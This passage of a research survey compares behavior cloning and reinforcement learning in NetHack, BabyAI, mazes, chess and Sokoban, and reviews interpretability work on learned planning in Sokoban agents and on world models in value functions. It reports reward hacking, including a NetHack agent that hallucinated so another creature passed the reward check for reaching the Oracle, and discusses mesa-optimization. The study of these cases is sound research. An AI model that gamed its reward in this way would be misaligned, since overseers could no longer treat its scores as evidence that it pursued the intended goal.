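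AutoAscend is only partly a non-optimizing expert. Its controller chooses between actions such as fighting and eating by checking fixed conditions, without comparing their consequences. But many of its routines are written to achieve small goals, such as finding food. It also has a routine for NetHack's Sokoban levels, where the player pushes boulders to clear a path. That routine has to search through sequences of pushes if it solves the puzzles itself, but not if it replays stored solutions. A script can therefore follow fixed rules at the top level and still contain goal-seeking parts, or even a search, lower down.

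### Clones of AutoAscend

Hambro and colleagues recorded 109,545 AutoAscend games, or 3.48 billion steps, with an average score of 10,105. They then trained networks with the same core architecture in several ways, ten times each. These were the average scores, first with a randomly chosen character and then with a human monk, one of the easier characters to play:

| Training | Random character | Human monk |
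|---|---|---|
| Cloning AutoAscend | 554 | 1,058 |
| RL alone | 868 | 2,046 |
| RL, kept close to a finished clone | 962 | 2,090 |
| RL plus the cloning loss | 1,282 | 2,809 |

With a random character, the clone earned about 5% of its teacher's score, and RL without any recordings earned about 9%. The best policy learned from the recordings and its own games at the same time, with one loss term for predicting the bot's moves and another for earning points. Keeping RL close to a finished clone improved on RL alone by less than the variation between training runs.

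Hambro and colleagues also tried three methods that learn from the recorded scores without playing the game. The best averaged 160 points, well below the clone, so access to the rewards wasn't enough to make these methods better than cloning. RL agents that played the game could discover useful behavior. Their scores sometimes stayed flat for a long time and then jumped. Hambro and colleagues associate these jumps with learning something new, such as praying when starving or kicking down locked doors. The clones didn't have to discover such behavior because the recordings already contained it.

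The length of the games helps explain why the clones did so badly. The median recording has 28,181 steps. If a clone matched the bot on 99.99% of steps, with errors spread evenly at random, it would get through only about 6% of games of that length without a mismatch. Many mismatches are harmless, but errors can compound once the clone is in a situation that the bot would have avoided. Another difficulty is that the bot keeps a record of the creatures and objects it has encountered. The clones received only the text on the screen, so they had to learn what to remember.

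Piterbarg and colleagues tried to close the gap by changing AutoAscend's code to log which of its strategies produced each move, then training clones to predict the strategy first and then the move. This raised the average score of a clone with a standard recurrent network from 658 to 931. Enlarging the part of the network that outputs moves, without adding the strategy labels, gave no such improvement, so this network's gain came from the information in the labels about how the bot selected its moves.

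The labels didn't help every network. A larger, transformer-based clone scored 1,318 points without them and 1,151 with them. Piterbarg and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, meaning the larger network fit its training games too closely. Their best policy, which combined the strategy labels, the recurrent network, cloning and RL, averaged 1,551 points, compared with 8,556 for AutoAscend.

More recordings also had a limited effect. As the number of training games rose from 10 to 100,000, the clones' scores leveled off at about 1,000, and doubling the size of the transformer lowered its score. But each network in this study trained for only 48 hours on one graphics processor. *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games* (2023) reports that cloning loss falls predictably as computing power, model size and data grow together. Its best NetHack clone outscored earlier neural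 agents by a factor of at least 1.7. The two results are compatible, because adding data helps less without enough computing power to learn from it.

A clone can also serve as the starting point for RL. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024) describes how the network may then lose abilities it learned from the recordings. For example, if its first RL games all end early, training may change how it behaves in later parts of the game that it no longer sees. The paper's remedies use about 8,000 AutoAscend games, all played as a human monk, to preserve those abilities.

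These scores are now out of date, but AutoAscend's advantage lasted for years. In late 2024, *Syllabus* still described RL agents that learn by playing NetHack as lagging behind both hand-coded bots and clones. By contrast, RL beat cloning in the table above, so the ranking of the two methods depends on network size and the amount of training.

In the more recent *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) gave language models 78 short, hand-written programs for tasks such as exploring a level or fighting a nearby monster. Without further training, 14 models averaged 84 points when they chose individual game commands and 318 when they chose among these programs. GPT-5, the strongest model tested, reached the fourth level of the dungeon in 84% of games with the programs and in 3% without them. GPT-5 was still far from winning, though stronger models now exist.

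Cupiał and colleagues also trained two smaller language models by RL. Training increased the depth the models reached 7.2 times as much when their actions included the programs as when they had only individual commands. The programs stayed fixed, so RL only had to improve how the models chose among them. In AutoAscend, by contrast, a fixed controller chooses among the routines. The score of an agent trained with these programs depends partly on scripts that no network learned.

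### How many examples a script is worth

In *BabyAI*, clones can match their teacher on most tasks, which makes it easier to compare what cloning and RL need. Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues (2018) built its 19 levels, in which an agent follows instructions such as "open the yellow door and go to the key behind you". The agent sees only the 7 by 7 cells in front of it. A scripted bot can solve every level. It keeps a stack of subgoals, so if a locked door blocks its way to a ball, it can look for the key first and then return to finding the ball. It also remembers which cells it has seen and finds its way with a shortest-path search. The bot is therefore partly a planner, much more so than a wall follower.

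With a million demonstrations per level, clones of the bot succeeded on 99% or more of attempts at most levels, but on only 77% at the hardest one. To compare cloning with RL, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues estimated how many episodes each method needed to reach 99% success. They also cloned agents that RL had trained, to see whether the source of the demonstrations mattered. The numbers for the three easiest levels in this comparison are ranges, in thousands of episodes:

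| Task | Cloning the bot | Cloning an RL agent | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball, with only gray boxes in the way | 8.4–12.4 | 1.5–2.1 | 15.9–17.4 |
| Go to the red ball, among objects of any color | 50–62 | 37–45 | 261–334 |
| Go to a named object | 148–193 | 74–82 | 903–1,114 |

Across the six levels compared, RL needed roughly 2 to 10 times as many episodes as cloning the bot. This is plausible because the demonstrations gave the clone a correct action for every step, while the RL agent got a single reward at the end of an episode, and only if it succeeded. The reward was larger for faster solutions, but it didn't show which of the agent's moves had been good.

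Surprisingly, the RL agents were better teachers than the bot. Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues put the advantage at 1.5 to 2 times on the last two tasks in the table, and it was larger on the first. They suggest this is because the RL agent and its clone have the same architecture. A network of that kind can do whatever the RL agent does with the same inputs. The bot receives the instruction already split into parts and searches the cells it remembers, and its clone has to approximate all of this with its own memory.

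Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues didn't test this explanation. Another possibility is that the RL agents behaved more regularly, for example by always taking the same one of two equally short routes. Either way, a policy that takes few lines of code isn't necessarily easy for a network to learn. This matters for arguments about simplicity, since a trained network's habits may be easier to learn by gradient descent than a script that a programmer would regard as simple. Cloning an RL agent doesn't necessarily take less training overall, because the RL agent for the third task needed about a million episodes of training before it could demonstrate anything.

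The choice of demonstrations also mattered. In another experiment, the researchers repeatedly trained a clone, collected missions it failed, and added the bot's solutions to those missions to the demonstrations. This reduced the number of demonstrations needed by a factor of 1.5 to 2 on two of the tasks and by more on the easiest one. The bot's rules didn't change, so a clone needs many demonstrations to learn from a script partly because some of them show situations it can already handle.

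These counts also depend on the network. *BabyAI 1.1* (Hui, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues, 2020) made small changes to how the agent processes images. On the task of going to a named object, these cut the average number of episodes RL needed from 1.3 million to about 440,000. Together with a new way of encoding what the agent sees, they also raised the clones' success on the hardest level from 77% to 90.4%. Results from 2018 and 2020 are therefore a poor guide to how much data a current network would need. The comparison between teachers is more useful, because its clones differed only in which teacher they copied.

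### Copying the search as well as the move

If an expert searches before it acts, an ordinary clone is trained only on the resulting action. In *Chain of Thought Imitation with Procedure Cloning*, Yang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) trained networks to reproduce the intermediate steps too. Their maze expert worked much like the shortest-path planner described earlier, marking cells outward from its own position until it reached the goal and then tracing the path back.

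They saved a picture of the marked cells after each step of this search. Calling the maze x₀, these pictures x₁, …, x_L and the chosen move a, the two methods minimize

Plain cloning: −log p(a|x₀)

Procedure cloning: −log p(x₁|x₀) − … − log p(x_L|x_{L−1}) − log p(a|x_L)

averaged over the recordings. In a new maze, the procedure clone receives only the maze. It predicts the first set of marked cells, uses that prediction to predict the next set, and continues until the path has been traced back to its own position. It then makes the move that its last picture contains.

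Yang and colleagues trained on up to 40 mazes and tested on ten new ones. In mazes of 32 by 32 cells, plain clones almost always reached the goal in the mazes they had trained on but never in the new ones. Procedure clones had success rates of up to 100% in the new mazes. Both methods copied the same expert, so plain cloning had failed to recover the expert's procedure from its moves. A plain clone might do better if it trained on thousands of mazes rather than 40.

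Yang and colleagues also tested whether extra information alone could explain the difference. They trained another clone to predict the search pictures as a side task, without using those predictions to choose its moves. This helped in smaller mazes but not in larger ones. The procedure clone also had the advantage of running its network once for every search step, which let it do more computation in larger mazes. But a network designed for planning in grids, which also repeats its calculations, still generalized poorly. The procedure clone seems to have benefited from having to use the search steps, not just from seeing them or doing more computation.

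The maze clone comes close to meeting Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer because it explores possible paths, finds one that reaches a marked goal and follows it. Cloning can therefore produce a policy that searches, at least if the recordings include the expert's search. A plain clone trained only on recorded moves might not develop the same procedure. The maze clone also learned from an expert that already searched, so a procedure clone of a wall follower would only learn to check the neighboring cells in the right order.

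A cloned procedure doesn't always involve search. In another task, two simulated robot arms swept a pile of particles into bowls. The expert was a script that computed the center of the pile, moved the tools there, and then moved them to a bowl. The procedure clone learned to predict these target positions before predicting the arm movements, but it didn't compare alternatives. It got 83.9% of the particles into the bowls, compared with 78.2% for the best previous cloning method.

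For a set of simplified Atari games, Yang and colleagues recorded the end point and the sequence of moves that a tree search had selected. Their clone predicted the end point first and then worked backward to the current move. It didn't reproduce the search, because it generated one future instead of weighing several. But it outscored the search when the games had a 10% chance of repeating the previous action. The search handled this randomness badly because it relied on a version of the game without it.

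Predicting every step of the expert's computation takes longer than predicting only a move, and someone has to decide which parts of the computation to record. Most of those parts are unavailable for a human expert. The method suits scripts better because a programmer can make them log any variable, as Piterbarg and colleagues did with AutoAscend's strategies.

### How a clone can beat its teachers

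A clone can also outperform its teachers by making fewer mistakes. Suppose many people play the same game, and in a certain position each finds the right move 60% of the time and otherwise chooses at random among four bad moves. A perfect clone of the group gives the right move a probability of 0.6 and each bad move 0.1. If the clone samples from these probabilities, it does as well as the people it copied, but if it always picks the most likely move, it is right every time in that position.

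Between these extremes, one can adjust a setting called the *temperature*, τ. A common method raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. With τ = 0.5, the right move in this example gets

0.6² / (0.6² + 4 × 0.1²) = 0.36 / 0.40 = 0.9

As τ approaches zero, this probability approaches 1. Lowering τ changes only how the policy selects from the network's predictions, so the network's parameters and the knowledge stored in them stay the same.

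*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) analyzes when such a clone beats the best of its teachers. The analysis assumes unlimited data and teachers who are equally likely to have supplied the answer in any given situation. A clone that samples from its unchanged probabilities can't beat the best teacher, because its expected reward is the average of the teachers' expected rewards. At a low enough temperature, the clone beats every teacher if always choosing the most likely answer would.

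Zhang and colleagues used chess to test whether a cloned policy can outperform its teachers. They trained several 50-million-parameter transformers to continue written records of games from the website Lichess. One model saw only games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. They measured the models' ratings in matches against the chess program Stockfish. At a sampling temperature close to zero, the first two models reached a rating of about 1500, well above anyone in their training data. The third did not surpass the players in its training data.

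The improvement came mostly from a few important positions. Lowering the temperature raised the first model's estimated chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players often play reasonably and then make one serious blunder. If different players blunder in different ways, the good move is still the most common one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a stronger player who makes random errors, but that a player rated 1500 does not. Consistent with this, the higher-rated group's moves varied less in common positions.

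Always choosing the most likely move hurts a clone's performance when most teachers make the same mistake. At the maze junction where the expert turned right 80% of the time but only the left turn led out, such a clone turns right every time and never gets out through that junction.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, repeated the basic result with facts about fictional people and places. They simulated experts who each knew some of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest, then trained GPT-2 on what the experts wrote. With 100 experts who were each right about only 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly when it always gave its most likely answer. On a typical question, about 20 experts knew the right answer, while the other 80 were spread over many different wrong ones. When the model chose answers in proportion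 to their probabilities, its accuracy stayed close to 20%.

Abreu and colleagues also describe two ways a clone can beat its teachers without averaging out random errors. The first requires teachers to contribute more where they are more competent. Suppose one script handles corridors perfectly but gets a quarter of its moves right in open rooms, and another has the opposite strengths. If corridors and rooms are equally common, each script is right 62.5% of the time. A clone that learns corridors from the first and rooms from the second is right every time, at any temperature. The second way is to combine different teachers' knowledge. If one expert knows the town where a person was born and another knows which country that town is in, a model trained on both might work out the person's country of birth, although neither expert could.

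A single deterministic script offers none of these advantages. A perfect clone gives the script's move a probability of 1, so lowering the temperature changes nothing. A wall follower that enters a dead end does so every time, so its recordings contain no majority of better moves for the clone to follow. Lowering the temperature may remove some of an imperfect clone's own errors, but this only brings it closer to the script. If a script makes random slips, its clone can learn to leave them out. The same is true if someone deliberately disturbed the script during recording, provided that the correct move is still the most common one.

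The clone can achieve these results without pursuing what its teachers wanted. The chess models were never rewarded for winning, and lowering the temperature after training couldn't have given them a new aim. Zhang and colleagues stress that their result shows only that errors were removed and offers no evidence of solutions that a human expert couldn't devise.

### High scores without the intended goal

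A higher score isn't evidence that a policy has the goal the score is supposed to measure. In Piterbarg and colleagues' NetHack experiments, adding RL to cloning raised the recurrent network's average score from 658 to 1,204. But the best policy trained this way reached an average depth of only 1.07 levels, compared with 1.11 for the best plain clone. The RL policy survived longer and collected more points near the entrance without getting any closer to the amulet. AutoAscend averaged 3.10 levels. Its habit of staying on the first level to gain experience may partly explain the gap, since a clone that copies this habit but dies early never starts to descend.

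*Insights From the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (2022) reports that many teams made a similar choice, improving their bots' scores at the expense of progress toward winning. A clone of such a bot would inherit behavior that earns points, even if neither the bot nor the clone represents points or the amulet.

RL can succeed in even less intended ways. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts a NetHack experiment in which an agent had to reach the Oracle, a character deeper in the dungeon. The agent succeeded in an unprecedented 40% of attempts. It had learned to make its character hallucinate, which makes creatures look like other creatures. The reward program checked only whether the Oracle's symbol appeared next to the agent, so another creature that looked like the Oracle counted as success. The score shows that training found a way to get the reward, but not that the agent was trying to reach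 the Oracle.

Two programs can also earn about the same score when only one of them has been told to win. Jeurissen and colleagues told an agent based on the language model GPT-4 to win NetHack. They then wrote a script to imitate it, using seven rules such as "fight nearby monsters" and "eat when hungry", none of which referred to winning. The agent averaged 285 points and the script 250, with large variation between games. They expected that a few adjustments would put the script ahead.

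In BabyAI's simplest level, the instruction names an object to go to, and the room contains only that object. Clones succeeded 100% of the time, but Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues point out that an agent can solve this level without understanding the instruction. Testing the clones with a second object in the room would show whether they follow the instruction or go to whatever they see.

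## Plans found inside agents trained by reward

We can't tell from a network's scores whether it plans, so researchers have looked inside some networks. The most detailed work is on agents trained with RL to play Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle that also appears in NetHack. In the version they used, the player must push four boxes onto four targets in a small grid with walls. Boxes can't be pulled, so a box in a corner is stuck, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

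### A network that does better with more time

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network on this game with a reward of 10 for solving a level, 1 for each box pushed onto a target, −1 for each box pushed off one, and a small penalty per step. Their method was *model-free*, meaning that the agent had no simulator of the game and no search program, so it had to learn whatever it needed from reward.

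The network's memory is a grid with the same layout as the level, and each square holds a list of numbers. When the network updates a square, it mostly uses the numbers on that square and its neighbors. The best-known version has three memory layers and runs all three layers three times before every move, with each run called a *tick*. The memory carries over to the next move, so the network can continue a calculation it has already started.

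After a billion steps of training, the network solved 99% of new levels from the easiest set. Guez and colleagues then made it wait for up to ten steps at the start of a level while the image stayed the same, and its success rate on medium-difficulty levels rose by about 5%. A simpler recurrent network without the grid-shaped memory did not improve from waiting.

A wall follower would gain nothing from waiting, but a network could use extra time for something other than planning. *Pacing Outside the Box*, a forum post from the research organization FAR.AI, presented a replication of the network as a clear example of a mesa-optimizer. A commenter asked whether the network might just be extracting more complex features of the level, as a deeper network would.

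Guez and colleagues defined planning by behavior. They asked whether a definition should exclude a network that had learned from examples to imitate a planner almost perfectly. Such a clone plans by their standard, but we have to look at its activations to tell whether it meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer.

### Reading a plan from the network's memory

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues trained a network of this design on 250 million steps of the game. The network solved 97.3% of new levels from the easiest set. The researchers would call it a planner only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and used them to choose its moves.

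Bush and colleagues first had to guess what form a plan might take. For each square of the grid, they asked from which direction the agent would next enter it and in which direction the agent would next push a box off it. Each question has five answers: up, down, left, right and never. They ran the agent on 3,000 levels, took the answers from what it went on to do, and trained probes to predict them.

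Each of the main probes used only 32 of the numbers that one layer stored for a square to predict the answer for that square. It had a set of weights for each of the five possible answers and picked the answer with the highest weighted sum. With 160 parameters and no input from other squares, it could hardly have solved the puzzle itself. Probes of the same kind did far worse when they received the picture of the level instead of the network's memory. Adding the memory for neighboring squares made little difference, so the network seems to store the answer for each square at the matching place in its memory.

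When Bush and colleagues drew the predicted directions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The plan is therefore more like a marked map than a list of moves. They also tested whether the agent stored a list, by training probes to predict its moves one to ten steps ahead. These probes did only slightly better than probes given just the level.

The arrows also show how a plan develops. Over successive ticks, a route grew from a box toward a target in some levels and from a target back to a box in others. Several routes could grow during the same tick. *Bidirectional* search, which works from both ends, suits Sokoban because the boxes and targets mark where to begin.

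Some routes changed before the agent acted on them. In one level, the first plan took a box down a short corridor, where it would have blocked the agent's way to another box. Within a few ticks, the arrows switched to a longer route. In other levels, two boxes initially had routes to the same target, and one of them was then rerouted. Bush and colleagues interpret such changes as evidence that the network evaluates its plans.

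These examples come from hand-designed levels, so they don't show how often this happens. Changing a level partway through is a better test. When a new wall blocked a planned route, the network planned another in all five examples. When a wall disappeared and opened a shorter route, the network switched in some examples but kept the old plan in others. It also planned routes from boxes to targets in levels that didn't contain the agent, though some of these plans later faded for unknown reasons.

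### What the extra time is for

The probes also help answer the commenter's question. Bush and colleagues made the agent wait for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and decoded its plan after each tick. The plans became steadily better predictions of what the agent later did.

They then built levels with a trap. A box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the first box onto the nearby target earns an immediate reward, but it closes the corridor. To avoid the mistake, the agent has to take account of something at the other end. These were the waiting times it needed to solve at least half of the levels:

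| Length of corridor | Extra steps needed |
|---|---|
| 2 squares | 0 |
| 6 squares | 1 |
| 10 squares | 2 |
| 14 squares | 3 |

Each extra step provides three ticks, so every four squares of corridor take about three ticks, as we would expect if a route grows by about a square per tick. In examples with the longest corridor, the decoded route grew backward from the far end, and the agent's first move changed once the route reached the entrance. General feature extraction could also take longer in a longer corridor, but that alone wouldn't explain why the first move changed when the route arrived.

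### Replacing the plan

To find out whether the agent uses the arrows, Bush and colleagues changed them. A probe's weights for an answer such as "up" also show how to make the network's memory look more like "up". If g is the list of 32 numbers for a square and w is the list of weights for the desired answer, the intervention is

g′ = g + w

They designed levels in which either the agent or a box could take a short route or a long one. Left alone, the agent chose the short route. The intervention added the weights for "never" along the short route and the weights for the right direction at the start of the long one. It counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated this with random vectors of about the same size. There were 200 levels of each type, and these are the success rates:

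| Layer changed | Agent's path: probe vectors | Agent's path: random vectors | Box's path: probe vectors | Box's path: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors did surprisingly well on the agent's path. Their success rate varied greatly between the five random sets, with a standard deviation of 37.9 percentage points in the third layer, so some sets must have worked often and others hardly at all. The agent had only two routes, so any disturbance of the short one may sometimes send it down the other. This can't explain the result for box paths in the third layer, where random vectors almost never worked and the probe's vectors worked four times out of five.

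Bush and colleagues also saved a copy of the network after every million transitions of training, up to 50 million. For each copy, they measured how well probes could read the plan and how many more of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels the network solved after waiting five steps. The two measures rose together, and waiting helped reliably only once the plan was readable. Both might have risen because the agent was getting better at the game, so the interventions are stronger evidence that it uses its plans.

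### Plans fifty steps long, and walking in circles

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) at FAR.AI trained their own network of the same design and tested it on harder levels. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, they report that a probe could predict at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. A typical level from the easiest set takes only about 30 steps to solve.

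Their interventions were less successful than Bush and colleagues', partly because their test was harder. They tried to change the direction of a box at ordinary moments in difficult levels, and the agent moved the box in the new direction 49% of the time. It often didn't when that direction would have left the box stuck. The rate rose to 82.5% when they counted a success if any of the alternative directions worked without trapping the box. After they stopped intervening, the network usually formed a better plan and followed it. A system that only executed the arrows in its memory wouldn't correct them this way.

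Taufeeque and colleagues also noticed that the agent sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduced its reward. Most of these circles began in the first five steps of a level. The decoded plan grew by 2.03 squares per step during a circle, compared with 1.37 at similar times outside one. When they made the agent wait for six steps first, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. They then trained new networks with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving, and these networks replaced much of their circling with standing still.

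The agent had apparently learned to delay by walking in circles until it had a better plan. RL can teach this because a few wasted steps reduce the reward much less than making the level unsolvable does. Plain cloning could teach it only if the expert also walked in circles, because otherwise each such step would raise the loss.

### How the network builds a route

A probe finds information in a network but doesn't explain how the network produced it. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, therefore examined the weights. For each square, every layer stores a cell state, which Bush and colleagues probed, and a hidden state, which the layer passes on to other parts of the network. Each state is a list of 32 numbers. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected by hand all 96 positions, or *channels*, in the hidden states of the three layers and identified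 59 as *path channels*, which store future moves. For example, a high value in a "box right" channel at some square means a box on that square will go right.

They tested this labelling by erasing what the channels had stored from earlier steps. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the success rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing only 37 path channels, chosen at random, still reduced it by 41.3%. The agent therefore depends heavily on the plan it carries from one step to the next.

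The network builds a route in several stages:

1. Weights that respond to the picture of the level place the first path values next to boxes, targets and the agent.
2. Other weights, the *plan-extension kernels*, copy a value to the next square in the same direction. A "box right" value spreads to the right from a box, or to the left from a target. Weaker kernels handle turns, so routes tend to go straight until something is in the way.
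3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The kernels carry these back along a route that has hit an obstacle, which erases its last few squares and lets another route take over.
4. If two routes give different directions for the same square, each value reduces the other until only the stronger one remains.

Some made-up numbers illustrate the last stage. Suppose "down" has a value of 1.0 at a box and "right" has a value of 0.9, and each update lowers each value by half of the other. The values are 0.55 and 0.40 after one update, 0.35 and 0.13 after two, and 0.29 and −0.05 after three, so the lead of "down" has grown from 0.1 to 0.34 and only "down" is still positive. In a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active when Taufeeque and colleagues removed the weights through which the two directions suppress each other.

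The network had trained only on 10-by-10 levels, and its plans faded over longer distances. When the researchers made the plan-extension kernels 1.4 times stronger, it solved a 40-by-40 level. They found the same kernels and the same competition between routes in four other networks trained from different random starting points.

### Is this search?

The Sokoban network clearly meets two parts of Hubinger and colleagues' definition of search, because it generates options and acts on one of them. It builds routes it hasn't yet followed, sometimes several for the same box, and replacing a route changes what the agent does.

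It is less clear whether the network compares its options. In their earlier paper, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that it doesn't search. They looked for a number representing each plan's value and didn't find one. The benefit of waiting also didn't track how much work a standard search program needed for the same level. The later paper shows why a value for each whole plan may have been hard to find. The routes compete square by square, and the strength of their path values decides the outcome.

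These values resemble estimates of how good a move is, since targets raise them and obstacles lower them. But they include no penalty for a longer route. The network tends to choose short routes because they connect a box to a target sooner and so get established first. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the network choose the longer of two paths. They still conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer, with a learned value function that differs slightly from its training reward.

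The Sokoban network has no score for length, but that is only weak evidence against this conclusion, because the shortest-path planner from the maze doesn't score complete routes either. That planner spreads outward from the robot and takes the first route that reaches the destination. The Sokoban network does something similar from both ends, but resolves conflicts less reliably. It also has part of a world model, because its kernels encode which square each move leads to and its negative values exclude impossible moves. So it performs a form of search specialized for connecting boxes to targets. Nobody has shown that it could use the same mechanism for a different goal.

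### World models implied by value functions

Many RL methods also train a network to estimate future reward. Two papers from 2026 ask how much such estimates contain about the environment. The relevant quantity in the first is the *Q-value*, the average return after taking action a in state s and then following the policy. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′|s, a) × [ r(s′) + γV(s′) ]

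The sum runs over the possible next states s′. P gives their probabilities, r is the reward for arriving, γ is the discount factor, and V is the average return from s′ onward. RL normally uses experience of the environment to find Q. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) instead take an agent's Q-values, policy and reward functions as given and look for the P that fits them best, a method they call P-learning.

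One goal is often not enough to determine P. Suppose a move can take a robot to cell A, B or C, and the bracket in the equation equals 1, 0.5 and 0 in these cells. A Q-value of 0.5 could mean that the robot always reaches B, or that it reaches A and C equally often. A second goal, for which the bracket equals 0, 1 and 0, distinguishes the two cases, because it gives a Q-value of 1 in the first and 0 in the second. Letcher and colleagues prove that if outcomes are random and the number of states is finite, as many goals as states are enough for almost all reward functions. If each action has only one possible outcome, one goal is enough for almost all reward functions.

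In practice, a few goals were often enough even where the theory required many more. Letcher and colleagues trained an agent to move the fingertip of a simulated two-jointed arm to four positions. The agent's Q-values were rather inaccurate, with a normalized squared error of 0.57, but the model extracted from the agent had an error of only 0.00012. New policies trained entirely inside this model were almost optimal at goals the original agent had never trained on, including turning the joints at a certain speed.

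In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) studied an agent in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The agent earns a reward the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, and it can collect a diamond only if it has an iron pickaxe. The researchers added or removed the diamond and the pickaxe without changing the rest of the scene. The agent's value estimate was highest when both were present in 95.6% of cases, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four combinations. The estimate therefore reflected the need for a pickaxe, not just the sight of a diamond.

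The same agent ended 69% of its games by walking into lava. Losing health reduced its reward, but dying in lava did not, and the agent had little reward left to earn late in a game. After Naderi and colleagues added a penalty of 2 for dying, it stopped doing this and collected more diamonds. The agent's behavior fits the reward as written much better than what the game's designer presumably wanted.

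But a world model in the value estimates isn't evidence of a goal in the policy. Letcher and colleagues' results for finite environments hold for any policy, including the wall follower. If a network were trained to predict the wall follower's returns for enough different goals, its estimates would be enough to reconstruct how the maze works, but the wall follower would still ignore the exit. The part of an agent that estimates reward can also differ from the part that acts, as the CoinRun agent showed. A plain clone usually has no value estimates, so P-learning can't be used to compare it with an RL agent.

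### Reward, task or network?

The Sokoban studies establish that training by reward can produce a network that makes plans and acts on them, but not that reward was the reason. The network's design certainly helped, because its memory has the shape of the level, its calculations spread from square to square, and it runs several times before each move, all of which suit a search for routes. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in versions with other numbers of layers and ticks, and in a more common type of image-processing network without recurrent memory. But Taufeeque and colleagues could reproduce only one of their main findings in a network of that type.

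The task matters too. Sokoban has a huge number of possible levels, so memorized solutions are of little use, and a move made without looking ahead can make a level unsolvable. Hubinger and colleagues expected both conditions, among others, to favor learned search. Evidence from other tasks is limited. Bush and colleagues obtained preliminary results in a simplified Pac-Man and consider it an open question whether a general-purpose network would learn to plan in an arbitrary environment.

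Separating these causes would require training the same network on the same levels by cloning. Guez and colleagues came close in 2019, when they trained a large and a small version of their network to imitate an expert policy for Sokoban. The large one predicted the expert's moves better on new levels, just as it had generalized better under RL. But they reported only how accurately the clones predicted moves and didn't examine their activations.

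Repeating that experiment with Bush and colleagues' probes and interventions would be informative, especially with two experts. If a clone of a Sokoban solver developed path channels, that would show that reward isn't necessary for them. A clone of a simple script, such as one that always pushes the nearest box toward the nearest target, would test whether the task and the network are enough to produce them. This clone would process the same levels with the same grid-shaped memory, but it could predict its expert without working out whether a push makes the level unsolvable.

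## What cloned networks represent, by kind of teacher

Researchers have studied the internal representations of clones of several other teachers, from a program that plays random moves to a chess engine that searches before it moves. Among these clones, one trained on a teacher that searches showed the clearest signs of looking ahead, but those trained on teachers that move at random had the most accurate models of the environment.

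### A random Othello player

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. A new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change color. Whoever has more discs at the end wins. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer called Othello-GPT to continue game records, which list the squares the players chose. The training data did not show the board or specify which squares are next to each other.

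One version learned from 20 million Othello games in which a program picked legal moves at random, without preferring any to another. The best possible clone of this program would have no preference either. It would therefore score 0 for the goal of winning on the goal-directedness measure described earlier, provided we count only legal moves as options.

Predicting legal moves still requires knowledge of the board, because whether a move is legal depends on the current colors of the discs. Othello-GPT's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. To check that it hadn't memorized games, Li and colleagues trained another copy only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves. That copy's error rate was 0.02%.

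They then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. A small neural network used as a probe was wrong on only 1.7% of squares at the best layer, compared with at least 25% when the Othello-GPT being probed had random weights. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time, which suggested that the network encoded the board in a complicated way. But the probes had been trained on the wrong categories. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) recounts how Nanda and colleagues later used linear probes to predict whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. These probes were over 99% accurate. The new categories are useful to the network because they make the rule for legal moves the same for both players.

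Othello-GPT also uses this board to choose its moves. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations until the probe's output changed for one square, while keeping the list of past moves the same. They had to repeat the adjustment in several successive layers, because later layers otherwise partly restored the original state. If the network relies on its internal board, it should then predict the moves that are legal on the altered board. Compared with those moves, its predictions contained an average of 2.68 errors before the change and 0.12 after it. For boards that could never occur in a real game, errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

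A network doesn't always use the board that probes can read from its activations. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) describes a one-layer version that predicted legal moves about 95% of the time. Probes could read the board from this version too, but interventions indicated that it didn't use this information to choose its moves.

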